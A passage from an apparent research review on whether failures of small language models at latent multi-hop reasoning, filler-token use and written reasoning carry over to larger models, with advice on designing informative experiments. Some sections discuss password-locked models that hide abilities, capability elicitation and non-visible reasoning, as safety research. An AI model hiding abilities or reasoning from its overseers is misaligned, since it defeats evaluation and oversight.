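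The paper describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. A difference in starting difficulty may explain the tension. Yuan and colleagues began with combinations of only two functions, which their model probably got right often enough to earn some reward.

Whether a model learns a procedure also depends on whether the training problems require it. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two maths skills separately mostly failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues point out that nothing in that training rewarded combining the skills, and their own model also failed to combine functions when they trained it only on single ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the training problems were pairs of ordinary maths problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model then scored 69% on chains of three,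 compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the separate problems.

In these experiments, nobody has clearly trained a model to solve problems that call for a qualitatively different approach. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained to write programs that simulate bouncing objects passed 60% to 70% of tests that combined skills in new ways, up from almost none, but stayed near zero on problems that needed such an approach.

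Part of the disagreement is about the word "capability". A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so Yue and colleagues would probably count the problem as one the model can already solve. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success, so by their definition the model lacks the capability, and training that raises the 1% to 50% brings it much closer to having the capability. The claim that reinforcement learning *only* sharpens is false for the string functions, where the original model almost never succeeded, but it may well be true of many ordinary benchmarks, where the original model already succeeds occasionally.

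### What if success needs a special curriculum?

Defenders of the original findings can accept all these successes. If a network learns to multiply only when somebody removes the steps eight tokens at a time, ordinary training doesn't teach it to multiply, which is what the original experiments showed. Bai and colleagues would largely agree, since they present their result as a pitfall of the standard training method. This matters in practice because developers can't design a curriculum for every procedure a model might need.

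The strength of this reply depends on what the new training supplied, as it did with the remedies for the reversal curse. Deng and colleagues gave their model worked solutions, and Bai and colleagues gave theirs the running totals. The reply works against both results, because neither shows that a transformer can discover long multiplication from questions and answers alone. It is weaker against the changes to position encoding and stopping rules, which supply no part of the procedure. It is also weak against the result from Yuan and colleagues, who told their model only whether its answers were right.

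The reply also depends on ordinary training being a single method. Models trained only on answers have scored 95%, 29% and less than 1% on four-digit multiplication, depending on their size, their data and whether they had been pretrained. The claim that ordinary training fails is therefore true of only some of those runs.

A comparison with people doesn't help the defenders much either. Dziri and colleagues point out that humans can multiply three-digit numbers after learning the basic rules. But schools teach those rules through a special curriculum of step-by-step worked examples, so the fair comparison is with a model that has also seen the steps. The strongest part of their case is that they ran that experiment, and GPT-3 still failed on larger numbers.

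### Limits that no training can remove

Some theorems establish limits on what transformers can represent. They show that no setting of the weights solves a certain problem, so a better curriculum can't overturn them. A well-known example concerns *parity*, which is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, but as the string gets longer, one digit has less and less influence on a transformer's output. Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers can't robustly handle a class of problems that includes parity.

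Theorems of this kind usually concern inputs of any length. They don't rule out a transformer that solves parity for strings of 20 digits, because a large enough network could store every answer. An experiment tests particular lengths, but only on particular trained models, so it doesn't show what other weights would do.

Multiplication isn't among the problems that these theorems rule out. *Faith and Fate* itself notes that all its tasks belong to a class that transformers can express. Its own theoretical argument is of another kind. If a model gets each step wrong with probability *ε*, and the errors are independent and don't cancel out, the chance of getting all *n* steps right is

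(1 − *ε*)^*n*

If only single-digit products count as steps, a four-digit multiplication has 16 steps and a nine-digit one has 81. With an error rate of 1% per step, a model would get about 85% of the four-digit problems right and 44% of the nine-digit ones. The formula applies to anything that makes occasional mistakes, including a person working by hand. It shows that accuracy must eventually fall as problems grow, but not at what size, because it doesn't determine how small *ε* can be. The 99% that GPT-2 Small reached on nine-digit problems would correspond to an error in about one of every 8,000 steps.

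Theorems about the limits of transformers also hold only under their assumptions. Many assume that the model answers at once, after a fixed number of layers, so they don't automatically apply to a model that writes out its steps or runs its layers in a loop.

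## Do failures in small or older models persist in larger and newer ones?

A theorem about what transformers can represent covers models of every size that meet its assumptions, but an experiment covers only the models it tested, which are usually much smaller or older than the ones people care about. Most of the evidence about how transformers store and combine facts comes from networks with a few layers, and the Spouses models date from 2024 or earlier. Pretraining is so expensive that researchers can rarely check whether such results hold for leading models, but one project has checked models of intermediate size.

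### Sixty-four pretraining runs

Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* belongs to the same series as the work on invented biographies. Its results came out in December 2025 and the full paper in 2026. The previous part compared language model designs by training models with fewer than 100 million parameters on artificial tasks. To see which findings still held, Allen-Zhu pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of web text.

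The designs differ in how they use earlier text. A transformer can access every previous token. A *linear model* stores earlier text in a continually updated memory of fixed size, so it needs less computation to process long texts. Allen-Zhu tested three linear designs, the simple GLA and the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. Many of the models also had *Canon layers*, a small addition that mixes each token's internal state with those of the three tokens before it.

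| Finding in the playground (under 100 million parameters) | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | All differences within the noise | Held |
| Linear models are worse than transformers at finding facts in the prompt | Visible but less convincing | Held |
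| Linear models learn chained lookups more slowly than transformers | All models failed | Nearly all models stayed close to chance |

The middle column comes from the previous part, at a scale typical of academic research. Someone who had only those results would have concluded that Canon layers don't help. With at least ten times as many tokens and better text, an 8-billion-parameter transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary one's final score on a broad knowledge test after about 30% fewer tokens. So the mid-sized experiment was less sensitive than either the tiny one or the large one. (Allen-Zhu was testing predictions from the same research programme, and did not report the runs behind one further finding that supposedly held, so the record may look a little better than it is.)

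Only the last row bears on latent reasoning. Allen-Zhu's two-hop test puts all the facts in the prompt. Three sentences give three people's birth years, and three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then complete a sentence with the birth year of one of the new people. Picking one of the three years at random scores 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other model scored within five percentage points of chance. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the 8-billion-parameter transformers' advantage.

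A score of 50% on 1,000 questions is far too high to be luck, since guessing would get about a third right. A model that followed the link a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would score 50% (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5). As a positive control, a similar prompt stated the birth year directly, among those of four other people, and every model got at least 99% right. The models could therefore read the sentences and produce a year, but they mostly couldn't follow the link.

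### The same kind of question in Claude Opus 4.5

Greenblatt ran a comparable test on a leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, as part of the January 2026 work on natural facts. For each step of a question, the prompt contained a table of every possible answer, such as the winner of the physics Nobel Prize for each year. The model only had to match entries from one table to the next, without writing out its reasoning. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

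Extrapolating from the 64 runs to Opus 4.5 would have given a badly wrong prediction. The two tests differ in several ways, so comparing them can't establish which difference mattered, but other evidence narrows the possibilities.

Size probably matters somewhat. Allen-Zhu trained transformers of all three sizes on a trillion tokens of the same web text, and only the largest scored clearly above chance. But a lack of parameters can't be the main obstacle, because a transformer at least 80 times smaller quickly became almost perfect at chained lookups in the playground, where its training data included examples of them from the start. The web text apparently contained too little material that could teach the same skill.

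Training data is therefore a better explanation than size. Llama 3 8B has as many parameters as Allen-Zhu's largest models but was trained on far more text, and it could answer some of the Spouses questions when Balesni and colleagues put the facts in its prompt. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of this kind of reasoning to pretraining early, because earlier parts of the series suggest that some skills are hard to add afterwards. Opus 4.5 also had extensive training after pretraining, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much each stage contributed to its success.

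The format may also have contributed. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining and gave them no worked examples. But other wordings and answer formats didn't change the result, and a model that had misunderstood the task would have scored well below 33%, because it would often have named a year that wasn't in the prompt. Repetition could still have made Opus's task easier. When a table comes before the question, a transformer first processes the table without the question, and a second copy lets it process the table again with the question in context. This matters less for the birth-year test, because the years come before the links. When a model reaches the statement that Ann was born in the same year as Bob, it could look up Bob's year immediately and store it for later.

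The 64 runs support the claim that this training recipe, a trillion tokens of filtered web text with no special effort to include reasoning, barely teaches models of up to 8 billion parameters to follow one link.

### Meaningless tokens before the answer

A prompt can give a model that must answer immediately more room to compute by putting irrelevant text, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. Researchers call these *filler tokens*. The model runs its layers at each of these positions, so it could in principle use them for part of the computation. Over about three years, researchers reported that models failed to do this, explained the failure, and then reported the opposite result.

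In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with rows of dots up to the same length. The dots didn't raise accuracy on any of eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Lanham and colleagues concluded that models don't use the extra computation for helpful unstated reasoning.

The test was unlikely to show a benefit on most of these questions, because even real written reasoning added fewer than five percentage points on seven of the eight sets, and on one of those it lowered the score. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, written reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. The dots didn't help on the algebra problems, the only set where they had much room to.

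Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, then tested whether a transformer could learn to use filler at all. They trained a model with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three items that add to zero, digit by digit, ignoring carries. On lists of 12 items, the model scored 100% with dots and 66% without them, which is close to guessing. But it learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions whose steps could be done in parallel. The dots gave no benefit when the model trained on dots alone, or on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones.

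Pfau and colleagues warned against extrapolating the failures of existing models to larger ones. They expected filler tokens to become useful if ordinary text contained enough parallel reasoning for models to learn from. But they thought commercial models of the time were unlikely to benefit, and that adding whole numbers was too simple a task for filler tokens to help large models.

Both expectations failed. In December 2025, Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, which tested many models on sums such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − …), with five to seven operations. The filler was a count from 1 to 100:

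| Model | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% |

The differences in the first three rows are small enough to be noise. Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to benefit measurably from either filler or repeating the problem, and Anthropic had released it a month before Pfau and colleagues' paper came out. The general claim about current models was therefore already out of date when the paper came out, but nobody noticed for well over a year.

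Newer models don't always benefit more from filler. GPT-5.1 is much more recent than Claude 3 Opus but gained nothing. On arithmetic, Gemini 3 Pro did far worse with the count, although repeating the problem raised its score to 68.3%. On natural facts, the count helped it a great deal, raising accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Someone who had tested only Gemini 3 Pro, and only on arithmetic, would have reported that filler is harmful.

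Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on competition maths problems from 45% to 51%. Greenblatt checked whether this was because filler changes how the model interprets the prompt, perhaps by making it look like a situation that calls for care. Leaving out the explanation of the filler, or calling the numbers "distractor tokens", made almost no difference.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) showed more directly, from inside the models, that the dots carry information that affects the answer. They studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose weights are public. They used pairs of questions that asked the model to add the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died, and copied the internal states at the filler positions from one question to the other. In about 13% of cases with 100 dots, the model answered the second question with the first question's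 answer. More often, the copied states only made that answer more probable, moving it from around 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking.

In their accuracy results, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 54% to 72% on adding a number to a recalled fact, and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, although the model had shown no clear benefit on Greenblatt's arithmetic. The earlier negative result therefore depended partly on the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that the choice of filler can also matter a great deal. On multiplication, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters did slightly better when the filler was Fibonacci numbers, but its accuracy fell almost to zero when the filler was the names of animals or colours.

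Size alone doesn't explain why filler began to work. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, far fewer than the 175 billion in the model that Lanham and colleagues tested. Something in how developers train newer models must explain at least part of the change, but it isn't clear what.

The original pessimism may still be partly justified. Filler adds positions that the model can process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler still can't solve certain problems that need ever longer chains of dependent steps, whereas one that writes out its reasoning can. In Greenblatt's experiments on natural facts, four-hop accuracy stayed at or near chance even with filler.

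### Can more parameters replace missing training?

Karmim and colleagues found that their models could combine facts about a person only if that person had appeared in composed statements. They argue that this failure must carry over to larger models because "no amount of parameters supplies a missing training signal". They repeated the basic test with models of 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters. Each model answered at least 93% of the single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1% of the two-hop questions. They also cite earlier work that found a gap in performance between single and combined questions in models with up to 175 billion parameters.

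Logically, adding parameters won't help a model learn a skill if the data contain nothing from which it could learn that skill. The measurements are consistent with this, but the largest model was only six times the size of the smallest.

The missing signal is hard to identify. Karmim and colleagues identify it as composed statements about the particular person. But the OLMo-7b model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned could draw some two-step conclusions about invented people who had appeared in no composed statement. Unlike the GPT-2 models, it had ordinary pretraining on a huge variety of text. It seems that practice combining other facts can substitute for practice combining these particular ones, at least when the connecting entity is familiar.

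So the argument holds when only the number of parameters grows, but not for scaling as it is usually done. Developers normally train larger models on more and different text, which may contain the signal in a form that the small experiment left out. Karmim and colleagues leave open a similar possibility, that related facts occurring near each other in long documents could substitute for composed statements.

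Yao and colleagues (2025) give a more quantitative account in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. According to Karmim and colleagues, they found that models can learn to answer questions with *k* hops without written steps, but that the data required grows exponentially with *k*. If the requirement is

*D* = *a* × *b*^*k*

for some constants *a* and *b*, then the longest chain that a model can learn from *D* examples is

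*k* = log(*D*/*a*) / log *b*

If *b* were 10, for example, each additional hop would take ten times as much data. A failure at four hops would then suggest that four hops take a lot of data, and that a model that only just manages two would need about 100 times as much to reach four. It would not be evidence about whether four hops are possible.

This fits the slow growth in the number of hops models could manage on natural facts. The fit is only loose because Yao and colleagues' result concerns questions of the kind the model practised, and a leading model's pretraining isn't a set of examples with a known number of hops. A change of design could also alter the relationship. A looped transformer can use one stored copy of a fact at every step, so each extra hop may be easier for it, which could partly explain why GPT-6 Astra manages four or five.

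### Shifted letters and the "mirage" of reasoning

The most ambitious extrapolation from small models concerns reasoning that a model writes out. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained transformers from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model receives a string and the names of two operations, writes the result of the first operation, and then gives the final answer.

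The models made no errors on combinations of operations they had practised. When training included every pair except the second operation applied twice, they got the whole solution right 0.01% of the time on that pair. They also failed on strings of three or five letters after training on strings of four. Sometimes they wrote the correct steps but gave the wrong answer. When the test only reversed the order of two different operations, their steps were wrong, but they still reached the right answer because the order doesn't affect the result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from the training data, and that its success depends on how far a question departs from those data rather than on the model's design or size.

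Sean Goedecke replied that a model with about 600,000 parameters may be able to apply the operations in sequence but not separate them into their parts, and he doubted that the results would carry over to models with 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters. He also objected that the paper never compares the models with people, who make plenty of mistakes on unfamiliar problems too.

The revised paper partly answers the first objection. It finds that models trained from scratch, ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, behave alike. Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model show similar trends when fine-tuned on the same tasks.

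This is a fair reply about parameter count, but the experiment doesn't also scale up the breadth of the training data. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on shifted letters learns no more about alphabets, procedures or following instructions than a tiny model trained on the same data, so it isn't surprising that they generalize alike. The fine-tuned models did start with broad knowledge, but narrow training strongly encourages a model to reproduce the format it has just practised. Their results are therefore a poor guide to what the same models would do with a clear explanation of the two operations.

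Any reasoner would have failed some of these tests. In the hardest conditions, the test used an operation that never appeared in training and whose name doesn't reveal what it does, so a score of zero there is no evidence about reasoning. The missing-pair test is a much better measure of reasoning, because the training data contained enough information to work out the answer.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which limits how large the error on new questions can be:

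test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here *B* is the largest possible error on one question, and Δ measures how different the training and test questions are, from 0 to 1. The theorem can't show that reasoning must fail on unfamiliar questions, because it gives only an upper limit on error. If no test question could have occurred in training, as when a model trained on four-letter strings is tested on five-letter ones, Δ equals 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*. Since no error can exceed *B*, this limit doesn't rule out any result, including perfect generalization.

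They also found that adding examples of the new combination, only about 0.015% of the data, was generally enough for the models to learn it quickly. This suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed and that their failure did not reflect a deep inability.

Later work supports the narrow finding more than the broad one. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with invented string functions. Reinforcement learning made Llama 3.1 8B better at combinations of functions longer than those it had practised, but imitating correct solutions, as Zhao and colleagues' models did, hardly helped. The letter experiments may therefore be a good guide to what models of many sizes learn from imitation on narrow data, but they are a poor guide to models that have also learned from broad text and from trial and error.

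### Which results travel

Comparisons between architectures have held up better across scales than claims about what a model of a given size can't do. In Allen-Zhu's study, with 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, the worst linear model with 1.3 billion parameters found the right birth year 72.5% of the time. At 8 billion parameters the failure had nearly disappeared, with every linear model scoring at least 94.9%, but transformers were still ahead at 99.5% or more. Changes in size and data tend to move all architectures' scores in the same direction, so they affect the ranking less than the scores themselves.

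This applies only to comparisons that found a difference. Comparisons of accuracy with and without filler found no difference in 2023 but a large one later. Another comparison found no benefit from Canon layers at the middle scale. Like any other negative result, a finding of no difference needs evidence that the test could have detected one. A comparison can also become impossible to check when every design performs at chance, as happened with chained lookups.

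Failures with an understood cause also tend to persist, provided that scaling up doesn't remove the cause. The reversal curse results largely from training a model to predict text from left to right, and this applies equally to a single-layer model and one with 175 billion parameters. A failure can also be caused by a lack of relevant practice in the training data, but the next model's training data often includes that practice. Researchers can also be wrong about the cause. Pfau and colleagues had a detailed reason to think that addition was too simple for filler tokens to help, but addition turned out to be one of the clearest cases where filler tokens help.

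An absolute failure seen at only one scale, with no known cause, is the weakest basis for a prediction. It has some value because many such failures persist for a while, as with four-hop questions about natural facts, but it gives little idea of when the failure will end.

*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) offers a chance to test these rules. It trained five versions of one small model on problems that require following a chain of links. The ordinary version, one that writes out its steps and one with added pause tokens all did well on chains of the length they were trained on and poorly on longer ones. Two recurrent versions, which pass their internal state through the network repeatedly, did better on longer chains. In one of them, the researchers traced this to a search procedure that the model reuses at each step. If comparisons and known causes carry over, the recurrent versions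 should keep their advantage in much larger models, but the version that writes out its steps may well no longer fail on longer chains.

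## How should an experiment be designed and reported so that its failure is informative?

Many of the failures in earlier sections are hard to interpret because the researchers left out a check that would have taken little effort. The steps below are in the order a team should take them, since failing an early check can make the later ones pointless.

### Before the main experiment

Before running the experiment, a team should write down the claim it wants to make and what would refute it. "This model cannot combine two facts it learned by fine-tuning" is a claim about the model, so a single success with any fair training recipe refutes it. "This recipe does not teach the model to combine facts" is narrower and takes far fewer experiments to support. Choosing between them after seeing the results is risky, because the wider claim nearly always makes the better title. *When fine-tuning fails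 to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) was first titled *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*. Its author took the new title from a reader who objected that the experiments covered only one model's chess abilities.

Next, the team checks that the model has learned the individual facts. When Balesni and colleagues paired an invented fact with a natural one, Llama 3 8B recalled over 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the natural ones. Its 20% accuracy on the combined questions therefore understates how well it combined the facts it knew. If all its correct answers came from questions where it knew both facts, it answered about 31% of those questions correctly.

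Recall is a weak check by itself. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used commercial services to fine-tune five models on facts such as the weight of an invented person called Zihipel. After 30 passes through the data, the three OpenAI models could repeat nearly all the answers they had trained on. But on questions such as whether Zihipel weighs over 150 pounds, the largest improvement from fine-tuning was from 38% to 45%. A model that can't use a fact to answer such a simple question is unlikely to combine it with another, so the check should also include questions that require using the fact.

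The team also needs a positive control that uses the same training method, data format, settings, prompt and scoring as the main experiment. For direct answers to two-hop questions, the best candidate is Llama 3 8B's partial success at combining one new fact with one natural fact. If a team can't reproduce that success, its procedure may be too insensitive to detect a model combining two new facts.

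### Scoring and repeating

Accuracy misses a model that has only begun to favour the right answer, so the team should also compare the loss on correct answers with the loss on shuffled ones:

*G* = (average loss on shuffled answers) − (average loss on correct answers)

The loss on an answer is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If *G* is 0, the model doesn't favour the correct answers. If *G* is 0.7, the correct answers are typically about twice as probable as the shuffled ones, since *e*^0.7 is about 2. The comparison uses real answers from other questions because a fine-tuned model soon learns what kind of word to produce. A model that has only learned to name cities will have a lower loss on every city, including the right one.

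Accuracy needs a carefully chosen baseline too. In one task, *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, by meemi and Järviniemi, gave GPT-3.5 a rule that turns each number from 1 to 6 into another. The model had to apply the rule several times and give the result. Random guessing gets one in six right. But the data left out cases where the result was the starting number, so a model that noticed this could get one in five. A model that could apply the rule once, and noticed that this result was never the final answer either, could get one in four. A score of 25% might therefore show only that the model can do a single step.

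The team should then repeat the training with several random seeds and report every run. Suppose one run out of five reaches 60% and the others score zero. The 12% average looks like a weak ability, but the model claim is false because one run clearly succeeded. Even five failures would not rule out a fairly high chance that another seed would succeed, as the earlier calculation for failed setups showed. Scoring each run at its best point in training, as Wu and colleagues did, can exaggerate a success, but it is the cautious choice when claiming that an ability is absent.

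### What to vary

If the failure persists, the team should change the features of the training that could plausibly have caused it:

- the data, by using varied documents instead of templates, or more two-step questions for each fact
- the order, by teaching the facts before or after the examples that use them
- co-occurrence, by putting related facts in the same document or in separate ones
- the objective, for example by training the model to predict only the answers or every word
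- the question format, by presenting the same information in a different layout

Success when related facts share a document helps locate the obstacle, but it may come from a shortcut. The other changes are less likely to reveal the answer, as long as the test questions stay out of the training data.

After that, the team should move from invented facts to natural ones in stages. If a question combines one invented fact with one natural fact, the model still can't have memorized the answer, but if both facts are natural, the team has to rule out shortcuts. If the model fails only on invented facts, the most likely cause is the way it learned them. If it also fails on natural facts it can recall, the case for a claim about the model itself is much stronger.

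The training settings should stay fixed while the material changes. Balesni and colleagues changed both, but they report in a footnote that in preliminary experiments, learning rate, number of passes and paraphrasing did not explain the difference. That makes the settings a less likely explanation for the success with natural facts than the main results alone suggest. But the footnote gives no figures, so readers can't judge how thorough those experiments were.

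Finally, the team should repeat the main comparisons in models of several sizes, because the trend may matter more than any single score. If accuracy is at chance in all of them but *G* grows steadily with size, larger models will probably succeed.

### An invented museum

Suppose a team invents a museum with 600 keepers, who each look after an object in one of 50 rooms. The team wants to know whether an 8-billion-parameter model can say at once which room holds the object that a keeper named Orla looks after. It trains the model on all the single facts and on two-step questions about 300 keepers, then tests it on two-step questions about the other 300. Random guessing would get 2% right.

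As a positive control, the team teaches the model that Orla comes from Finland, then asks for the capital of Orla's country. The table shows five possible outcomes of the project. A dash means the team did not run that setup.

| Setup | Facts not learned | Control fails | Only one recipe tried | Another recipe works | Every recipe fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 40% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
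| Two new facts, steps written out | 15% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Control: one new fact and one natural fact | 2% | 2% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two new facts, templates | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two new facts, varied documents | – | – | – | 18% | 2% |
| Two new facts, several keepers for each object | – | – | – | 30% | 2% |
| **Strongest absence claim** | Run claim | Run claim | Recipe claim | Recipe claim, for templates | Model claim, for now |

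The score for two new facts taught with templates is 2% in every column, but it supports very different conclusions. If the model never learned the facts, the score is no evidence about combining them. If the control fails, the procedure may be unable to detect the ability. Once the control succeeds, failure with templates supports the recipe claim, provided that several seeds agree. (Extending it to other models requires testing them too.)

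Sharing objects between keepers lets the model practise finding an object's room in questions about other keepers. If that works, the model claim is false, but the claim about templates could still be true. If every recipe fails, a model claim is reasonable, but only about pairs of new facts, because the control has shown that the model can sometimes combine a new fact with a natural one. None of the columns supports a kind claim, which would need a theorem or a well-understood cause that applies to every model of the kind.

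### Does fine-tuning draw out what a model can do?

Developers often fine-tune a model on a task to find out whether it has an ability that ordinary prompting doesn't reveal. They reason that a model develops nearly all of an ability such as playing chess during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to connect the prompt to that ability. This should take little data and shouldn't depend much on the details of the fine-tuning. If so, failure after competent fine-tuning would be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

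The chess experiments suggest that details such as prompt format can matter a lot. GPT-3.5 received the moves of a game and had to choose the next one. Some prompts gave the moves in a single block of standard notation, while others gave them one at a time, as messages between the user and the model. Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences among the single-block prompts, but the move-by-move versions remained clearly worse. No fine-tuned version matched GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that continues text instead of chatting, which made illegal moves at most about 0.25% of the time without fine-tuning.

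The same author later ran a cleaner test on a task GPT-4o-mini could already do, judging whether a tweet is positive or negative. The prompt asked only for an evaluation of the text, so the model had to learn from 256 examples what kind of evaluation to give. Four versions of the dataset used different labels for positive and negative tweets: 1 and 0, the words themselves, 0 and 1, and "Horizontal" and "Vertical". The author trained three models on each version.

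With all four sets of labels, the model learned the task and could also do it in French. But when the prompt asked for the opposite of the model's evaluation, only the first two sets ever produced a model that could comply. Someone who had used only "Horizontal" and "Vertical" as labels might have concluded that GPT-4o-mini lacked the ability to do this. The dataset was small and deliberately uniform, so more varied examples might have removed the difference between labels. The author also hoped to use such effects to overturn published evaluations of AI models, but had not managed to.

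Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives several ordinary reasons why training on demonstrations may fail to elicit a model's full capability. A model may do best with a strategy that no human would demonstrate. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did, so imitating people could have made them worse. Good demonstrations are expensive, and there may be too few of them. The optimization may fail to find a solution. Some abilities, such as learning from experience over a month, may arise by generalization from shorter tasks, when nobody can train a model on examples that long.

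These reasons don't all apply equally to synthetic experiments. Templates make examples easy to produce, so there are usually enough of them, although they may lack variety. A written solution prescribes a strategy for reaching the answer, but a direct answer doesn't. Failed optimisation is a serious possibility in both cases, as the multiplication experiments showed. A difficulty specific to synthetic experiments is that fine-tuning must both teach the facts and draw out the ability to use them, so a failure may come from either part.

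Redwood Research also gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to work in many cases. If a model performs well in one situation and badly in a very similar one, a small change to its weights may be enough to close the gap. For instance, developers can use very few examples to train a model out of refusing requests, because "do not refuse" is a simple rule. The chess result counts against this argument, since the two formats differ only slightly and the gap remained.

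*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* uses the password-locked models mentioned earlier to check how well fine-tuning draws out an ability. They make a good positive control for the training method because the researchers know the ability is there. Redwood Research points out that a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one that is missing for natural reasons, and that the test covers only levels of performance already observed.

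Fine-tuning is therefore a useful way to look for an ability, but one failed attempt doesn't set an upper limit on what the model can do. A commenter on the chess study made the more defensible claim that trying very hard at fine-tuning may reveal more than trying very hard at prompting. That could well be true, but few synthetic experiments involve that much effort.

### Was the fine-tuning service too weak?

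Researchers can fine-tune a private model only by uploading examples to the developer's service, which then gives them access to a fine-tuned copy. OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, but critics of some negative results suspect that its service adjusts a small *adapter*, a set of extra weights added to the model, and leaves the original weights unchanged. They note that OpenAI's prices didn't include a charge for storing the finished model. That would be surprising if each customer had a complete copy, because even a small model like Llama 3 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes.

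The dispute arose over the GPT-3.5 study, in which meemi and Järviniemi tested whether the model could work on two problems at once when it had to answer immediately. If it could manage six steps on one problem, perhaps it could manage five on each of two, or ten in total. They fine-tuned it on 900 to 1,700 examples of each type of task.

They found no sign that it could. The model handled five operations fairly well when it had one pile of rocks to add to and multiply. With two piles, it had some success with three operations on one and one on the other, but did poorly with three on one and two on the other. It was almost perfect at adding the results of two number rules when each rule applied once, but it never learned to apply both twice. The researchers called their results "quite preliminary".

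One commenter found this surprising because earlier researchers had trained models to handle several problems at once. The commenter had seen other puzzling failures by GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's service seemed to be the common factor. The commenter proposed testing the model with many solved examples in the prompt. If the model succeeded that way, the fine-tuning must be much worse than it should be, and the failure of the fine-tuned model would be uninformative.

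The researchers had already tried this, and they repeated it with 50 examples. The prompted model got about 60% right when it had to apply one rule twice, but did poorly when it had to apply the rule three times. It failed when it had to apply two rules once each, while the fine-tuned model solved that problem almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had clearly taught the model something that the prompt had not, and had also taught it to add about 50 numbers at once.

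This answers the strongest version of the objection, that the service barely works. The check can expose a bad service, but passing it doesn't show that a service is good, because training all of a model's weights might have done better still. One of the researchers then tried to train all the weights of open models but didn't have enough computer memory. The most useful comparison would be between an open model trained in full and the same model trained with an adapter on the same data.

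Wu and colleagues later supplied some of the missing evidence about fine-tuning services. The OpenAI models memorised nearly everything, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained through Google's service, didn't memorise even the training questions. If they then failed to combine the facts, that would not be evidence about Gemini's ability to do so. Balesni and colleagues based their suspicion that OpenAI's service held GPT-4o back on this study. Across all five models, accuracy on reworded or otherwise changed questions about new information averaged 37%. The study had no fully trained open model for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of this poor result comes from the services.

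The dispute matters less for the main Spouses result, because two open models failed too. For GPT-3.5, the failure supports at most a recipe claim about this service, not a claim about transformers in general. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that fine-tuned language models can learn to work out the final order after a series of rearrangements, and that a well-chosen preliminary task can steer them towards a method that generalizes better. That task resembles the one with number rules, but it doesn't require a model to solve two separate problems at once.

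### How to word the result

A report should state the claim, the conditions, the exact model and the date, then list the variations that the team tried and those it didn't. The untried variations are the easiest to leave out and often the most useful to include, because the next team can start with them. The report should also give the numbers for each run. Meemi and Järviniemi ran several fine-tuning runs for each task but described only one representative run in detail, so readers can't see how much the results varied.

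In the museum example, a team that had tried only one recipe could write:

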